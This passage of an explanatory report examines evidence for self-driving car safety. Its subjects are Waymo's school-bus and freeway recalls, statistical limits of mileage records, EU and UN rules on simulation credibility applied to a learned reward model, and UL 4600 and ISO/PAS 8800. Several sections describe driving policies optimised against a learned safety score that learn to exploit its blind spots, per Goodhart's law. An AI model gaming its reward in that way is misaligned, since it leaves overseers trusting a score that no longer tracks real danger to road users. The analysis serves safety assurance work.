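| NTSB's investigation | January 2026 | Open, with no finding on the probable cause |
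| NHTSA's recall query, 2,895 vehicles | 6 November 2026 | Open, with no finding |

NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the new software. The agency keeps the total confidential, and its query is not a finding that the fix failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

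The word "most" doesn't show whether the rate went up or down. If 40 of 100 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the update was complete and the other 60 in the next 30 weeks of school, the weekly number would have fallen by 55%, but the problem would still be there. To measure the change, NHTSA would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The Austin incidents were discovered because the district's buses carry cameras.

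### Why the crash rate did not reveal the problem

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that about two dozen incidents in Austin had led to no collisions by January, so they don't appear in the crash comparison. The comparison would hardly have changed even if the behaviour had been much more common. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 1,000 school buses in 100 million miles, and one pass in 5,000 injured a child. That would add an average of 0.2 injury crashes to the 67 Waymo already has over that distance, an increase of 0.3%.

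Traffic violations reveal such behaviour sooner than collisions do. They are also much closer to what a critic should detect, because passing the bus is dangerous whether or not a child steps out. A critic trained only on collisions would have had no examples of this behaviour.

Other rare situations have caused similar problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. In a later recall, NHTSA warns that cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo also issued two more recalls,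 one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it wouldn't have included them.

### Why each major software change reopens the question

The 3/n rule assumes that the rate stays the same for all n miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, and the August 2025 release shows that a new version can handle a situation worse than the previous one did. Waymo combines the versions because dividing the miles would leave too few for a precise comparison. The combined record is a fair measure of the fleet's safety so far, but a weaker guide to the safety of the current version.

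The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time. Even if no one had died, those miles would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 15 times the national average. Evidence builds up much faster for more common outcomes. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a new version does better.

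Even at four million miles a week, a new version would need about 16 months without a death to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then. Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence if the change is small, but engineers have to judge how small it is. One change to how the software predicts other road users' behavior turned out to affect how the cars behaved around school buses.

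Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle. At that point the new version has no driverless record of its own, so the decision depends heavily on simulation. Regulators have begun to accept simulation, but only under certain conditions.

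## UN and EU rules on when a simulation can be believed

In the European Union, a manufacturer can use simulation to help show that a driverless vehicle is safe, but must also show that the simulation is credible. The European Commission set out the conditions in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type-approval, the official check a vehicle design must pass before sale. In June 2026 a UN forum voted for worldwide rules with similar conditions. The EU conditions cover simulations used as evidence of safety, so a reward model that developers use only for training may never have to meet them.

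### Which rules apply, and when

The table shows where the three sets of rules stand in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Binding across the EU |
| UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement | Voted in June 2026, expected to apply from late January 2027 | Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement | Voted in June 2026 | Each country decides how to put it into its own law |

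The EU regulation covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking systems. The EU has so far capped registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules for valet parking so that the EU could lift the cap for these systems, but it did not change the credibility assessment.

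The two UN votes took place on the same day, and the rules are identical, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July (UN, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. That would take objections from 13 of the agreement's 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

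The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after the vote, each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text or explain in writing why it can't. The vote alone therefore does not oblige Waymo to do anything.

The UN draft's simulation rules closely resemble those in the EU text. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a post by rFpro, which sells driving simulators, reports that manufacturers must state their tools' scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

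### The credibility assessment applied to a reward model

Suppose a manufacturer simulates a million drives, scores the safety of each one with a reward model trained on simulated frames, and submits the scores as evidence. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure. The reward model is then probably part of what the EU regulation calls the toolchain, the set of simulation tools that support the safety case.

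The manufacturer has to describe the toolchain, the aim of each test, the assumptions and the known limits. These define an "envelope" within which the authority will accept the tool. For this reward model, the envelope might be dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. If every hazard in the training clips began with the car's own mistake, as in ReSim's scripted manoeuvres, the envelope should exclude hazards caused by other drivers. The regulation lists low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, so a manufacturer whose simulator can't render glare needs other evidence for that case.

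The manufacturer must test the software for logical and numerical flaws and search for combinations of inputs that make it behave unrealistically. These tests do little for a neural network, because its code can run perfectly while its learned weights give the wrong score. Sensitivity analysis, which is also required, is more useful. The manufacturer changes one input at a time, such as the height of the sun or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and records how much the score changes. This analysis would have shown that a small change in the language-image reward for the Ford van was enough to move the target speed from a stop to full speed.

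Models with a random element must also be repeatable. A world model that starts from random noise would have to store that noise so that an assessor could generate the same video again.

**Comparing with physical tests.** The manufacturer chooses the measures, sets a threshold for agreement and shows that the tool meets it. It can check the simulated sensors, vehicle and surroundings separately or together. To check the reward model, it could stage 100 scenes on a test track, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the scores. Suppose the scores match in 95 scenes, but in the other five, which have low sun, the simulated frames score 0.3 and the real ones 0.8 because the model misses the danger in the real frames. The average difference over the 100 scenes is 0.025, so the tool could pass or fail depending on whether the manufacturer reports the average or the largest difference.

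The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tool behaves the same way in situations the manufacturer did not test, which no list of scenarios can guarantee for a neural network.

**Quantifying uncertainty.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the input data and in the model's parameters and structure, then works out how much these uncertainties could change the result. If the result is uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Suppose real scores scatter around the simulated ones with a standard deviation of 0.1. A drive that scores 0.55 in simulation could easily score 0.45 on the road, so the manufacturer might raise the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.7, a margin of two standard deviations. That margin allows for errors in predicting the real score, but not for any difference between that score and real danger.

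The manufacturer must store every version of the tool that produced evidence, record what changed and who reviewed it, and supply an up-to-date "simulation handbook" with each release. The manufacturer may carry over results from earlier assessments, so a new version doesn't automatically require new physical tests.

A change to the tool triggers these duties. If the manufacturer retrains the driving policy to raise its score but doesn't change the reward model, the tool's version number stays the same. The policy may now drive in ways that weren't in the original 100 scenes, so the old comparison may no longer hold. *Sim2Val*'s estimates have the same weakness when developers reuse old pairs of tests.

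### What the assessment would miss

The table shows how these requirements apply to the four places where a learned score can stop tracking danger, still assuming that the manufacturer submits the scores as evidence.

| Source of the fault | Most relevant requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Compare simulated sensors with real ones | The chosen average hides rare conditions |
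| Events | Compare simulated traffic and vehicle motion with real ones | The test scenarios omit a type of hazard |
| Labels | State the aim of the test and justify the assumptions | The score matches on road and simulator, but ignores near misses |
| Optimisation | Document changes to the tool | The policy changes and the tool doesn't |

The least obvious gap is in the labels. CARLA's infraction score ignores near misses, yet a reward model that predicted it perfectly on both real and simulated frames would do very well in the physical comparison. The regulation lists fitness for purpose as one of its five properties, so an assessor could object to the score on that ground, but only after noticing the problem.

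Even these requirements do not apply if developers use the reward model only for training. The assessor decides how closely to examine a tool by considering how severe the consequences of an error would be and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. A training reward would merit close examination by these criteria because it influences the system a great deal, but the clause covers only tools in the toolchain, which the regulation limits to tools used for validation. An authority auditing the company's safety management could still ask about the reward, though the credibility rules would not require it to.

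The finished vehicle must pass physical tests, including a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h and a vehicle ahead braking at 6 m/s² or more. It is reasonable to regulate the car's driving rather than its training, since the public is exposed only to the driving. However, a policy can stop for every dummy and still have learned from its reward to leave cyclists too little room.

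After approval, the manufacturer must report injury crashes without delay and certain other events within a month or a year. Driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, as in Waymo's recall, would not count as a "critical occurrence", because that term requires a collision. If the manufacturer changed the software to remove an unreasonable risk, it would probably have to report the event within a month, but by then it would already have found the problem itself.

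Some governments want regulation to cover more of the development process. Summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe a Dutch proposal from October for an "AI Management System". It would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and control changes, without a separate technical test for each product. A training reward would be much more likely to come up in an audit of those processes. Another set of summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Japan has proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace. Any resulting amendments could take years, as GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for the working group's final drafts.

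### A road measurement that can prove a claim false

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, offers a way to keep checking a learned score after approval. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Developers attach safety performance indicators to those claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the threshold is crossed, the claim is false or its evidence is no longer good enough, and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

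A developer might claim that a learned safety score recognises danger on real roads. A suitable indicator is the share of real near-crashes that it scores as safe, with a limit of 5%. The developer first sets the score above which a moment counts as safe. The CARLA-trained model that Çakar and colleagues tested on YouTube videos gave near-crashes an average score of 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, the average near-crash would count as safe, and the model would probably exceed the 5% limit by a wide margin.

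The developer also needs a way to find near-crashes that doesn't depend on the score, or those the score misses will never be counted. Safety-driver takeovers, complaints from other road users and a random sample of footage watched by people would all help.

Suppose the developer collects 200 near-crashes and the score rates 18 of them (9%) as safe. If the true share were 5%, a result this bad would occur only about 1% of the time, so the claim has almost certainly failed. Smaller samples are harder to interpret. With two misses in 60 near-crashes, the measured share is 3.3%, but the true share could be as high as 10%. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 60 near-crashes with no misses to show that the share is below 5%.

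A score that called everything dangerous would never miss a near-crash, so the developer needs a second indicator for false alarms in ordinary driving.

Training a policy on the score makes the indicator even harder to interpret. Suppose a fleet has 100 near-crashes per million miles, of which the score detects 90 and misses 10. A policy trained on the score learns to avoid 80 of the 90 it detects and none of the 10 it misses. The fleet now has 20 near-crashes, and the score still misses 10 of them. The indicator has risen from 10% to 50%, although the score is unchanged and the roads are safer.

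The number of missed near-crashes per million miles is easier to interpret. In this example it stays at 10. If it rose to 30, the policy would be moving into situations where the score fails to detect danger, as expected from Goodhart's law.

The European Commission is also studying safety performance indicators for the UN rules, though it uses the term more loosely to mean any measurement that tracks road safety. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested two simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A learned score would be hard to justify if it did no better than distance to the vehicle ahead on the same data.

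### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which the International Organization for Standardization can issue faster than a full standard. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Under the specification, developers must derive safety requirements for each AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They must also manage training and test data as carefully as other safety-related work, including by checking for gaps in coverage. These requirements are the basis for testing the component, arguing that it is safe enough, and monitoring it after release. Developers also need reason to trust the software tools they use to build the component.

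A reward model that stays in the data centre is not part of the vehicle, so much of this applies to the policy it trains. But the requirements for data and tools give an assessor a reason to ask about the reward. If the policy must keep a safe distance from cyclists but its training signal never penalised a close pass, the data have a gap. The specification sets no numerical limit for such gaps, and the developer has to argue that any that remain are acceptable.

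### Who should set the thresholds

The UN rules deliberately leave many numbers open. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The EU's credibility assessment is also flexible because, according to its text, driving systems and simulations differ too much for one detailed procedure to suit them all. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the UN rules' technology-neutral approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety", according to The Korea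 Herald.

Goodhart's law is also a reason to allow some flexibility. Developers can train for a fixed, published test, as they have with planners trained on NAVSIM's score, but it is harder for them to prepare when an authority can choose new scenarios.

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to justify its tolerance for differences between simulation and reality, but the credibility rules give no number to compare it with. One company could accept a typical error of 20 centimetres in the gap to a cyclist, and another could accept a metre. An authority can reject a weak justification, but different authorities may apply different standards, and under the UN agreement an approval from one country counts in the others.

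A September paper by the British government, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules but describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework, not "definitive validation" of the technology.

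The EU's new rules for valet parking are stricter. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, the car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with anything in its path or crossing it. Requiring zero collisions is practical in a car park, where a slow car can nearly always stop in time. On a fast road some collisions are unavoidable, so a regulator who wanted a fixed limit would have to decide how many to allow.
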